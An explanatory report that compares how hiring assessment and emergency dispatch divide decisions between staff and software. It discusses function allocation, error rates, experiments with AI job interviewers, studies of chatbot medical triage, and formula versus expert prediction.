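# Dividing Decisions Between People and Machines: Hiring Assessment and Emergency Response Compared

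## How a hiring decision and an emergency response are made, step by step

Many organisations now divide decisions about people between staff and software. An employer may use a program to rank job applications before a recruiter reads any of them. An ambulance service may use one to analyse the sound of an emergency call and estimate the chance that the patient's heart has stopped. Engineers call the problem of dividing a job between people and machines *function allocation*. They have worked on it since the early 1950s, when the job was air traffic control.

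Hiring and emergency response are useful to compare when studying how to divide decisions between people and machines. Both start with more cases than anyone can examine closely and end with a few of them getting something scarce, a job or a medical team. In between, people make several smaller decisions, mostly about where to look next. The two settings differ in pace (weeks for hiring, minutes for emergencies), in the consequences of a mistake, and in whether anyone later discovers it.

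### One application

Suppose 200 people apply for a job as a bookkeeper, and one of them has kept the accounts of her family's shop for nine years but has no certificate. Her application depends on software before she starts it, because a program orders the advertisements on the job site where she has to find this one. She uploads a CV and fills in a form. Software may then split the CV into fields for employers, dates and skills.

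Next, a recruiter or a program screens the applications against the stated requirements and may reject an applicant who lacks a required certificate. A recruiter reads the remaining applications, perhaps in an order set by a ranking program, and invites 20 people to a test or an interview. The interviewers mark the answers, and the hiring manager compares the marks and draws up a shortlist of three or four. After a last meeting and a check of references, one person gets an offer, which that person may turn down.

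People in the trade often call all of this "matching". In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review built around 40 representative works on recruitment software, Zhao and Wei (2026) object that the word covers several distinct decisions. They distinguish *qualification* (evidence that a person meets job-related criteria), *preference* (the willingness of either side) and *selection* (the filtering that materially affects who gets access to a job). A platform's records of clicks, applications and replies mix up who was able to do a job, who wanted it, and whose profile the platform displayed. A program fitted to those records might give the bookkeeper a low score because recruiters rarely answer people with CVs like hers, and a recruiter who reads "match: 41%" will probably take it as a judgement on her bookkeeping.

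Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the software files an applicant's nine years of keeping a shop's accounts under "retail", the ranking program uses the wrong category and the interviewers never meet her. Zhao and Wei point out that a single quality score for the final shortlist hides such errors.

The two reviewers also grade each system by what its owners permit it to do: observe, recommend, prepare an action, or execute one, such as sending a message to a candidate. None of the 40 works they reviewed establishes that software can safely make the final employment decision alone. They picked the works by judgement and had no independent second coder, so the count is weak evidence of what employers do. Still, they searched several fields and company documents, so they would have been unlikely to miss solid evidence for fully automatic hiring.

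### One emergency

The emergency example is a rider in rural Wales whose horse has fallen on her and whose friend rings 999. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest account of what happens next. Its researcher spent more than 50 hours among the staff who send out Wales's specialist critical-care teams, sat through about 50 hours of discussions and meetings, and then took coded notes on 22 hours of work over five shifts. The study covers one control room, and three of its five authors belong to the service. To meet ethics rules, the researcher sat where the screens were unreadable, so the notes record what people said to each other much better than what they clicked.

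The call-taker, who is usually experienced but has no clinical training, picks one of 36 question scripts based on what the friend says. The answers produce a code of five or six characters, and local policy assigns each code one of five main priority levels, from Red1 down to Green3. The choice of script can depend on what the friend says first. If she starts with "she's fallen off", the call-taker may open the falls script, which has questions about the fall but none about the horse lying on the patient. The code then records a fall from a modest height, and the horse appears only in a short free-text note, if at all.

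*Triage* means sorting patients or calls by urgency. *Under-triage*, as in this example, means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* means rating it as more urgent than it is. Wilson and colleagues describe triage as a preparatory decision that people make to improve a later, more important one.

An ambulance dispatcher responsible for that part of Wales deals with the call in the ordinary way. Meanwhile two other people, a critical-care clinician and an allocator, watch the same calls for the whole country in 12-hour shifts. Their teams can bring the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit to a roadside or a field, by helicopter or by car. Nearly 2,000 calls come in each day, and on average 15 incidents get such a team. The pair reach those 15 through a chain of decisions:

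- The decision to view. Each call is one line on a list: time, place, approximate age, code, a few words of free text. The list holds about 100 calls when things are quiet and can hold 250 when they are busy, and fewer than 50 fit on a screen. A click opens the call-taker's fuller notes. The staff open more than half of all calls.
- The decision to interrogate. The clinician listens in on the live call, types a question for the call-taker to put to the friend (is the horse still on her?), or contacts a crew at the scene. Fewer than 2% of calls get this far.
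- The decision to dispatch. Under 1% of calls end with a team on its way. Occasionally the clinician skips the interrogation and sends one at once.

Much of the information the pair use at the last step is not in any database. They know which crew started the shift with faulty equipment, which hospital is short of beds, and roughly when a busy team will be free. They keep this shared knowledge up to date by talking. The researcher counted an exchange about every two minutes. The most common kind was an update on the general situation, and the staff gave these updates, prompted or unprompted, about three times as often as they asked for them.

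*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency clinicians about the equivalent chain in the United States, where staffing and rules differ. The dispatcher's notes reach the crew by radio and on a screen in the vehicle, and the crew form a picture of the scene on the way. On arrival they revise it using what they see, the patient's history and the monitor. At the hospital they pass on what they know through a spoken report and an electronic record that the hospital's system may be unable to read. The triage nurse then rates the patient's urgency again. Unlike the control room staff, she can see the patient and check again in ten minutes. A dispatcher who has rated a call wrongly has to wait for someone at the scene to report a change.

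### Four functions, each with its own level

Separating the kinds of work within each step makes both processes easier to divide between people and machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions that designers can automate separately.

Acquiring information covers the application form, the CV software and the scripted questions on the phone. Analysing it means turning it into an estimate, such as a *machine score*, a number that a statistical model or AI system gives a case. Selecting a decision means choosing what to do based on the estimate. When a machine does this but leaves the final decision to a person, its output is a *recommendation*, and a person who departs from it makes an *override*. Carrying out the decision means, for example, sending a rejection email or messaging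 a crew to go to its helicopter.

Each of these functions can be automated to different degrees. The usual measure is a ten-step scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At the bottom, the person does everything unaided. Further up, the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then only one. Above that, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at the next step it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Near the top, it acts and informs the person afterwards, and at the last step it acts without involving anyone. Used alone, the scale implies that more automation always means less human control, which is one reason to apply it to each function separately.

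In the Welsh control room, people acquire the information using a script, and a fixed rule turns the code into a priority level without human judgement. A clinician selects the critical-care response, and people carry it out. An employer whose website rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside "driving licence" has automated all four functions for that criterion, but may have automated nothing else.

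Parasuraman and colleagues argue that, in deciding how far to automate each function, designers should first consider how a given level of automation affects the mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill of the person still involved. Only then should they consider how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its actions are.

The Welsh staff agreed very strongly that a machine should stay in the early part of the workflow, helping them choose which calls to open. If it suggested a dispatch, they would want to see its reasoning and the evidence behind it, with each statement traced to the patient, a bystander or a paramedic. One of them compared this with asking a colleague, who answers in a few words and does not need a carefully phrased question. Staff also talked about listening to calls. For example, a clinician who heard a baby crying on a call about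 a choking child would ask whether that baby was the patient.

These are opinions about tools that the staff had only imagined, and people may well change their minds after using a good one. The practical argument is stronger, because everything the staff use to choose which calls to open is already in one electronic system, and its supplier offers a way to add content to the list. A machine that suggested dispatches would need live feeds from many systems, including some that do not yet exist. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a machine helping to choose calls would have very little information, because it would see only a single line of text.

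### Fitts's list and its critics

Attempts to set general rules for dividing tasks between people and machines go back to a report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints its eleven statements. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns in them, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, performing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which included computation), and doing many different things at once.

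Parts of the list are out of date. Machines took over long-term storage long ago, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. Read literally, though, the list still gives a rule that anyone can apply, which is to assign each function to whichever performs it better, the person or the machine. In the Welsh control room, the machine would then scan the 250 lines and the clinician would deal with the crying baby, which is roughly what the staff themselves concluded.

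The rule assumes that a job stays the same when part of it moves to a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002) dispute this in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, where "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a table of who does what leaves out automation's main effect. They would instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

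When a machine suggests a dispatch, a clinician in the control room will want to know what information it picked up and from where. To find out, she has to read an extract from the call record, possibly on the screen she was using for something else, while other calls wait. The machine has taken over one decision, but she now has to check its work. Similarly, a recruiter who used to read all 200 applications and now reads only the top 20 no longer knows the whole field well enough to notice if those 20 were poorly chosen. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored an automated system detected its failures more slowly than people who did the task themselves.

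Fitts's report already made much of this objection. It urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take control when it breaks down, and it noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand. By 1962 Fitts was calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou still defend it because its critics do not explicitly answer whether a designer should automate a given function, and they are right that a designer needs an answer. The list remains a fair first guess at which steps to try automating, but it cannot show whether the resulting arrangement works, because the person's job is now different from the one the list compared.

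### Counting the errors

Judging whether an arrangement works requires counting its mistakes, and the usual measures are easy to confuse. In an example with invented counts, a program flags calls for the critical-care pair on a day with 2,000 calls, 20 of which need the pair.

| | Needs a team | Does not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 99 | 117 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 1,881 | 1,883 |
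| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the condition sought, here 20 of 2,000, or 1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the program flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged, 1,881 of 1,980, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that have the condition, 18 of 117, or about 15%.

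So a program that looks excellent on sensitivity and specificity is wrong in roughly five flags out of six. The reason is the base rate, and a formula makes the dependence plain:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If the same program, with the same 90% and 95% rates, screens applicants of whom 20% could do the job well, the top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the bottom is 0.18 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22. The share of its flags that are correct rises to about 82%, although the program is no better. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is a poor guide when the condition is rare. The program in the table classifies about 95% of calls correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly but miss every patient who needed a team.

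Whether 15% is good enough depends on the step. At the decision to view, a wrong flag wastes a click and a few seconds, and the share of true cases in the flagged group is still about 15 times that in the whole list. At the decision to dispatch, a wrong flag that nobody catches ties up a helicopter team. Flags can also fail at the viewing step. The Welsh service once let its call-takers mark calls that they thought would interest the critical-care pair. The marked calls included many that did not need a team and left out many that did. The pair had an extra list to check and saw no benefit from it, and the service removed the feature. People set those flags, but a program reading the same line of text would have the same limited evidence.

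Most programs produce a score and show a recommendation, called an *alert*, only when the score is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The hub staff make the same tradeoff by judgment and adjust it throughout the day. They try to review most of the list on a quiet shift and open fewer calls on a busy one, so a fixed threshold would match their own only some of the time.

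### The two settings side by side

All these measures require knowing the right answer, which is harder than it looks from the table of counts. An ambulance crew can usually establish whether a patient's heart had stopped. But Wilson and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine the value of a clinician's decision to open a particular call, even afterwards, because it depended on which other calls were waiting at that moment. Employers see how well the people they hired perform but learn almost nothing about the people they turned away, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. Firms often use recruiters' past choices as a substitute for the right answer, but a program's agreement with those choices doesn't show that the choices were right.

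| | Hiring | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days or weeks; a recruiter can reread a file | Seconds to minutes for each decision on the phone; the hospital desk can look again |
| Volume | Varies with the vacancy; often arrives in a batch before a closing date | Nearly 2,000 calls a day in Wales, day and night |
| Base rate | Depends on the vacancy and on where the employer sets the bar; can be a large share | Very low for the gravest conditions; under 1% of Welsh calls get a critical-care team |
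| Cost of missing a true case | A capable person loses a job, and the employer loses a good worker, usually without noticing | Death or lasting injury |
| Cost of a false alarm | A poor hire: wages, training, colleagues' time, perhaps a dismissal | A scarce team is away when another patient needs it |
| Reversibility | Easy until someone else accepts the post, then very hard | Staff can upgrade a call at any time but cannot give back the lost minutes |
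| Whether anyone learns the true answer | Months later for those hired; almost never for those rejected | Often for the diagnosis; rarely for whether another response would have helped |
| Whether the person can contest the decision | Afterwards, by asking for reasons or bringing a claim where the law allows, if the applicant knows how the employer decided | During the event, by ringing back or insisting; a formal complaint comes after any harm |

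## Letting a machine question the applicant or the patient

Asking questions and judging the answers are separate jobs, although one person often does both. A recruiter who interviews the bookkeeper decides what to ask next while still forming an opinion of the last answer. An organisation can have a machine ask the questions and leave every later decision to people. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, it then automates only information acquisition.

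Whoever asks the questions limits what anyone can judge later, so letting a machine ask them is a less cautious place to start than it looks, even though the machine decides nothing. The call-taker who opened the falls script for the rider in Wales didn't decide whether to send a helicopter, but her choice of script meant the critical-care pair might never learn about the horse.

Until recently, a machine could only ask fixed questions through a form or a recorded phone message. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can now hold a spoken conversation and choose follow-up questions. Employers have tested this far more thoroughly than hospitals or ambulance services.

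### An AI interviewer for call-centre jobs

The best evidence comes from the Philippines, where PSG Global Solutions recruits customer-service staff for large American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment there with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. Applicants who spoke to an AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive. The detailed counts come from the August 2025 draft of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025).

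The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The AI interviewer spoke by phone. It said at once that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, with up to 14 topics such as the commute, shift work, career goals, past jobs and education, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes.

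Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skill. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the recording, transcript and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month later | 46 | 54 |

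The 12% increase is about ten extra offers per thousand applicants. With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps in offers, starts and one-month retention. The figures include everyone the firm assigned to a group, so applicants who hung up on the AI or never took the call count against it.

Jabarian and Henkel report that 17% more of the AI group were still employed after a month, but the whole difference arose before people started work. Dividing their counts shows that, among those who did start, about 82% in both groups were still there a month later. Most of the difference came from offers. The AI group received more of them, so about 10% more of that group accepted one. The rest arose between accepting and starting, when many people in this business skip the training or fail the client's checks. Of those who accepted, 73% of the AI group started, against 69%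 of the human group. The gain is still useful to an employer, but it is weak evidence about who stays once the work begins.

The firm's own recruiters expected different results. In a survey of 173 of them, 61% thought the AI's interviews would be of lower quality, 48% expected worse retention and only 15% expected a higher offer rate. The firm ran the survey after the experiment had ended, and 133 of the recruiters had already reviewed AI interviews, so most answered with some experience of the tool.

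### Did the AI ask better questions?

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to what they call "controlled variance". When 131 recruiters share the work, each covers the guide a little differently, so two applicants' interviews differ partly because of who conducted them. The AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, though it still responded to what each applicant said.

The transcripts give this some support. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. Half of the AI interviews covered ten or more, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI and used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences, all of which were associated with getting an offer in the human interviews. They made fewer small noises of agreement and asked fewer questions. Fewer questions may be good for the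 firm's statistics, but an interview is also the applicant's chance to find out about the job.

Topic coverage may not explain much. Human recruiters were much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough, and these short interviews lower the average number of topics without reflecting poor interviewing. The number of topics also did not predict offers once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores, the recruiter and the job. On their stricter measure, 42% of the AI's interviews were "comprehensive" (at least eight topics, an engaged applicant, and a natural beginning and end), only slightly more than the human recruiters' 39%. The AI may also reach more applicants before a competitor does because it can call at any hour.

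A bigger difficulty is that the experiment changed two things at once. In the human group, the recruiter who held the interview also judged it, while in the AI group a recruiter judged an interview she had not held. Part of the gain may therefore come from separating interviewing from judging, whether a person or an AI does the interviewing. The experiment had no fourth group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

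Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher marks than those held by recruiters, but relied on those marks less. The average was 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, and the difference came entirely from fewer ones and more twos. When a recruiter had held the interview, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview mark was associated with a rise of about 9 percentage points in the chance of an offer. When the AI had held it, the rise was about 4 points, and the English test score counted for more. With controls for the recruiter, the job and the applicant's background, the rises were closer, at about 10 and 7 points.

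Leniency may explain some of the higher marks, since the AI group did no better on the analytical test and slightly worse on the English one. But leniency alone should have produced more people who accept an offer and then fail the client's checks, and the AI group had fewer of them. The recruiters may have changed their standard, but the people who met it were at least as likely to turn up.

### Failures, waiting and cost

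The AI system broke down in 7% of its interviews. In another 5%, the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine.

It also moved some of the waiting from before the interview to after it. Among people the firm hired after remote interviews, the median wait for a first interview fell from about half a day to a third of a day, but the median wait between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. A recruiter can decide quickly after speaking to someone, but has to review a backlog of recordings without having met the applicants. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI interview and 19 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

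The savings are modest where wages are low. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in the Philippines at about $2.48 and an AI interview at between $1.30 and $3.03, plus a one-off $10,000 to set up the system. The firm would recover the setup cost after 10,000 ÷ (2.48 − 1.30), or about 8,475 interviews, at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest. These figures are stylised rather than taken from the firm's accounts, and the calculation leaves out the extra days that applications spend waiting for review.

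Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm after the study was complete, and he has a five-year agreement for further access to its data. The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

### What call centres can tell other employers

The experiment covers entry-level jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month, with a steady supply of applicants and steady demand from clients. Each recruiter decided whether an applicant met a standard and could make an offer to everyone who did. An employer filling one bookkeeping post cannot make 12% more offers. Better interviews could only help it choose a different person, and the experiment did not test how recruiters choose among finalists.

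Speech is also part of a call-centre worker's job, so an interview that rewards lively exchange and a good vocabulary measures something the employer will use. But Zhao and Wei warn that an automated interviewer can converse fluently and still ask irrelevant questions or reward a style of talking that has nothing to do with the work. The woman who kept her family's accounts for nine years might well be terse on the phone, and such an interview could mark her down for it.

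In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian judges that current voice AI is probably best suited to structured roles that employers fill in large numbers. A month is also a short test in an industry where, by some American estimates, up to 60% of workers leave within a year.

### Giving the recruiter a report

In the Philippines, the AI collected the answers and people scored them. Other systems also give the recruiter a summary that includes scores. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these systems in two experiments. The AI interviewer comes from micro1, an online recruitment platform, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with it.

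The program reads the job description, lists the skills the job needs and asks about each one in a conversation of 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. The recruiter gets a report that rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", an overall score out of 100, a score for suspected cheating, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters mostly don't open the link, so in practice the program does much of the judging as well as the asking.

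In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues split those 1,108 at random. One set of recruiters saw a CV and a keyword-based score for each candidate, and another set saw these and the AI report. Both sets drew up shortlists, and a hiring manager interviewed everyone on them without knowing which shortlist each candidate came from. Of the candidates picked with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those picked without it. Since every candidate had finished the AI interview, differences in willingness to take it cannot explain the gap.

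The shortlists were small, though. The estimated gain is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, so the data are compatible with gains of about 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment put the interview into a live recruitment for a junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. Half the pipeline worked as usual, and in the other half applicants had to take the AI interview before a recruiter looked at them. Finalists from the AI route passed the last interview 20 percentage points more often, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The difference also mixes the effect of the AI screening with self-selection, because only about a quarter of the people invited took the interview, and those who did may have wanted the job more. Aka and colleagues looked at LinkedIn five months later and found a new job listed for 23% of those who had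 passed the AI interview, 21% of those who had failed it and 16% of those who had never finished it, so finishing the interview was more closely associated with a new job than passing it.

The report seems to help recruiters who already have the CV mostly because CVs are unreliable, especially now that applicants use AI to write them. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI could find no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of these yes-or-no judgements. That is good evidence that the AI can tell whether someone knows any JavaScript, but weaker evidence for the finer grades that the report also gives.

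The AI report improved predictions more when a candidate's CV contained less information. Using older records from the same platform, Aka and colleagues trained one model on ordinary information about candidates and another that also had the AI report, then compared how well each predicted the final interview result. They used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the report raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. They therefore treat their own experiments, which covered junior technical jobs, as the upper end of what an AI interview can add. The outcome throughout is whether candidates passed another interview, and they have no data on job performance.

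### Applicants who leave

A machine can interview thousands of people while taking almost none of recruiters' time, but the interviews still take applicants' time. Three-quarters of the applicants micro1 invited dropped out. Some were surely no loss to the employer, but dropouts are not harmless in every setting.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested a more rigid format, in which applicants record answers to set questions on a website and neither a person nor a machine responds. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded audio or video interview, a live online interview with a person, or no interview. The share of applicants who continued was 45 percentage points (about 53%) lower with recorded interviews than with no interview, and 1,019 of the 2,535 people assigned a recorded interview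 finished it. Live interviews lowered the share by 17 points, but that group had only 94 people.

The people who left included many of the best qualified, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. In a separate experiment, Avery and colleagues asked more than 600 people who had shown interest in the jobs to consider the formats as hypothetical cases. Participants thought an employer would invite more candidates to a recorded interview, so they expected more competition. They also thought the process was less fair.

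Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool also scored the same recorded answers. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting whether applicants had a job a year later and how senior it was. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, clustered together, and were influenced by the answer to the first question. Employment and seniority measure success in the labour market generally, as rewarded by other employers, not performance in the jobs that Avery and colleagues advertised.

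So a recorded interview may give better evidence on those who take it but lose half the applicants. The Philippine applicants responded far better to their AI interviewer. When the firm let applicants choose, 78% picked it. They could talk to it at any time, it replied to them, and the interview was a third to a half as long as micro1's. In a later survey, applicants found the AI less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). Only 14% of those who received the survey completed it.

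People who picked the AI scored lower on both tests than people who picked a recruiter, so a firm can use the choice as evidence of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a model that Jabarian built with Pëllumb Reshidi from the same data. If the firm ignores the choice, it hires more people, both strong and weak. If it uses the choice without telling applicants, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants end up worse off than if it had assigned interviewers at random. An applicant who picks the AI because it is available on Sunday evening may not know that the employer could count that choice against her.

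### Patients who describe their own case

Unlike all these applicants, a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot speaks first and decides what is worth mentioning. The conversation doesn't follow a guide written by an employer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested how well people assess medical problems with help from a language model. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever source that person would normally use. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in about 56%. People who used the same models named a relevant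 condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 45%, and they did no better than the group without a model.

The models had the knowledge, but it did not always come through in the conversations. People left out important details and did not always take up a correct suggestion from the model. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

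The participants were healthy people playing patients, and someone with a real headache may try harder or panic. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may well choose the right action more than 56% of the time. A test on written cases would not show whether they also draw out what a patient forgets to say.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, faced such a test within weeks. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature Medicine*, presented 60 clinician-written cases in 16 versions each, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies, such as a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, but did worse where the danger was still building. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within a day or two. When a friend or relative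 played the symptoms down, its advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

The 52% depends on which emergencies the clinicians wrote, and a set with more strokes would have produced a lower figure. It is also a share of emergencies, which are a small part of what people ask a chatbot about. A written case is easier for the program than a real conversation because it puts every relevant fact into one message, which Bean's participants often failed to do. But it is also harder, because the program can't ask a question and the patient can't add that the symptoms are getting worse. The test doesn't show how often real users go wrong, or whether they would have done better with a search engine or a nurse on the phone.

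The finding about friends and relatives is harder to dismiss, because emergency calls often come from someone other than the patient. The rider's friend might easily say she's only winded.

### Why set questions suit the interview better

The call-centre firm knew before the first call which 14 things it needed to learn from every applicant, and it planned to compare their answers. Consistency helps here because differences between interviewers' habits add noise to the comparison. Applicants also have strong reason to answer fully. When they mislead, they usually claim too much, and a direct question about JavaScript is a fairly good check on that.

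Callers to an emergency line may instead understate the problem because they are frightened, embarrassed to be making a fuss, or trying to reassure both the patient and the call-taker. Asking "Is she all right?" tends to prompt a yes. It helps to ask about something the caller can see or hear, such as whether the patient can finish a sentence or what colour her lips are.

Emergency services use set questions to make sure that somebody asks about breathing even when the caller is shouting about blood. A chatbot that waits for the patient to volunteer symptoms lacks this safeguard. But the order and choice of questions matter much more than in a job interview. A patient who has stopped breathing can't wait through ten minutes of questions on 14 topics, and the fact that decides the case, like the horse in Wales, may not be on any list. A clinician who is listening to the background as well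 as the answers can ask about something the caller hasn't mentioned, such as a baby crying.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in hiring. An AI interviewer that breaks down in 7% of calls is a nuisance to an employer, who can call the applicant again the next day. An emergency service that let an AI agent answer its line would need a person ready to take over within seconds, and a rule for when to do so. If the program forgets to ask the bookkeeper about her family's shop, the recruiter can notice the gap in the transcript and phone her, but the question about the horse has to be asked while the friend is still on the line.

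## Where machine scores are more accurate than experts

In the Philippine call-centre experiment, a machine collected applicants' answers and recruiters weighed them. Research on prediction gives some reason to divide the work the other way round. People are good at gathering facts about an applicant or a patient but less good at combining them into one judgement. A simple formula usually combines the same facts at least as well.

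The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for rules over expert judgment in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a view, while statistical prediction applies the same rule to every case, a rule that may be as simple as adding up points on paper. Meehl found only a few studies that compared the two, and the rule usually did as well as the expert or better. Researchers repeated the comparison for decades. In the book's 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the expert.

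The published version of the review behind that figure, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), is slightly more favourable to experts. It found experts clearly better in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and formulas clearly better in 33% to 47%, with little difference in the rest. Where the two perform about equally, the formula is still the better choice if experts' time is scarce, as in the Welsh control room.

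### Predicting how well people will do a job

Most of those studies concerned medicine and psychology. The best evidence on jobs comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. It compared predictions with later outcomes such as supervisors' ratings, promotions, training results and university grades.

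They measured accuracy with a *validity coefficient*, the correlation between the prediction and later outcome. A coefficient of 0 means the prediction is useless, and 1 means the outcomes line up with it exactly. For job performance, the coefficient was about 0.28 when people combined the evidence by judgement and about 0.44 when a formula did, an improvement of more than 50%.

The difference an employer would notice is smaller than that percentage suggests. Suppose someone picks two employees at random and bets that the one with the higher prediction will perform better. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, the bet wins about 59 times in 100 with a coefficient of 0.28 and about 65 times with a coefficient of 0.44, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The formula helps, but it still ranks the wrong person first about a third of the time.

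Kuncel and colleagues took care to make the comparison fair. With one partial exception, the formulas never used information that the judges lacked, and the judges sometimes had more. They excluded formulas whose builders had chosen which facts to use after seeing who succeeded. They also lowered the accuracy figures for formulas with fitted weights, because weights fitted to one group predict less well for the next. The judges included experts who knew the jobs and the organisations, but the judges were still less accurate than the formulas on every outcome.

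The samples are fairly small, at about 2,000 workers on each side, and the search for studies ended in 2008. Supervisors' ratings are also a rough measure of performance, which lowers both coefficients and probably makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, for example, correcting for it would raise coefficients of 0.25 and 0.30 to 0.32 and 0.39.

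### How an inconsistent judge loses accuracy

Judges lose accuracy partly because they give the same fact more weight for one person than for another. In an invented example, a recruiter marks applicants for a bookkeeping job on a work test and an interview, each out of 10. On Monday, after correcting a new colleague's sums, she gives the test 80% of the weight. On Thursday, after a client complains about a rude clerk, she gives the interview 80%. Her weights average 50% each over the month, which happens to be the best rule, but she loses accuracy by varying them between applicants.

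| Applicant | Test | Interview | Mark if read on Monday | Mark if read on Thursday | Fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 4 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Bela | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Carl | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

If she reads Anna's file on Monday and Bela's on Thursday, Anna gets 8.0 and Bela gets 6.0, even though Bela did better on both the test and the interview. Any fixed rule that gives higher scores for better marks would score Bela above Anna.

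Psychologists calculate the size of the loss with the *lens model*, in which a judge sees a person's future through a set of clues. If the judge has no valid insight beyond a weighted sum of those clues, the calculation is a multiplication:

judge's validity = validity of the best formula × agreement between the judge's average weights and the best weights × the judge's consistency

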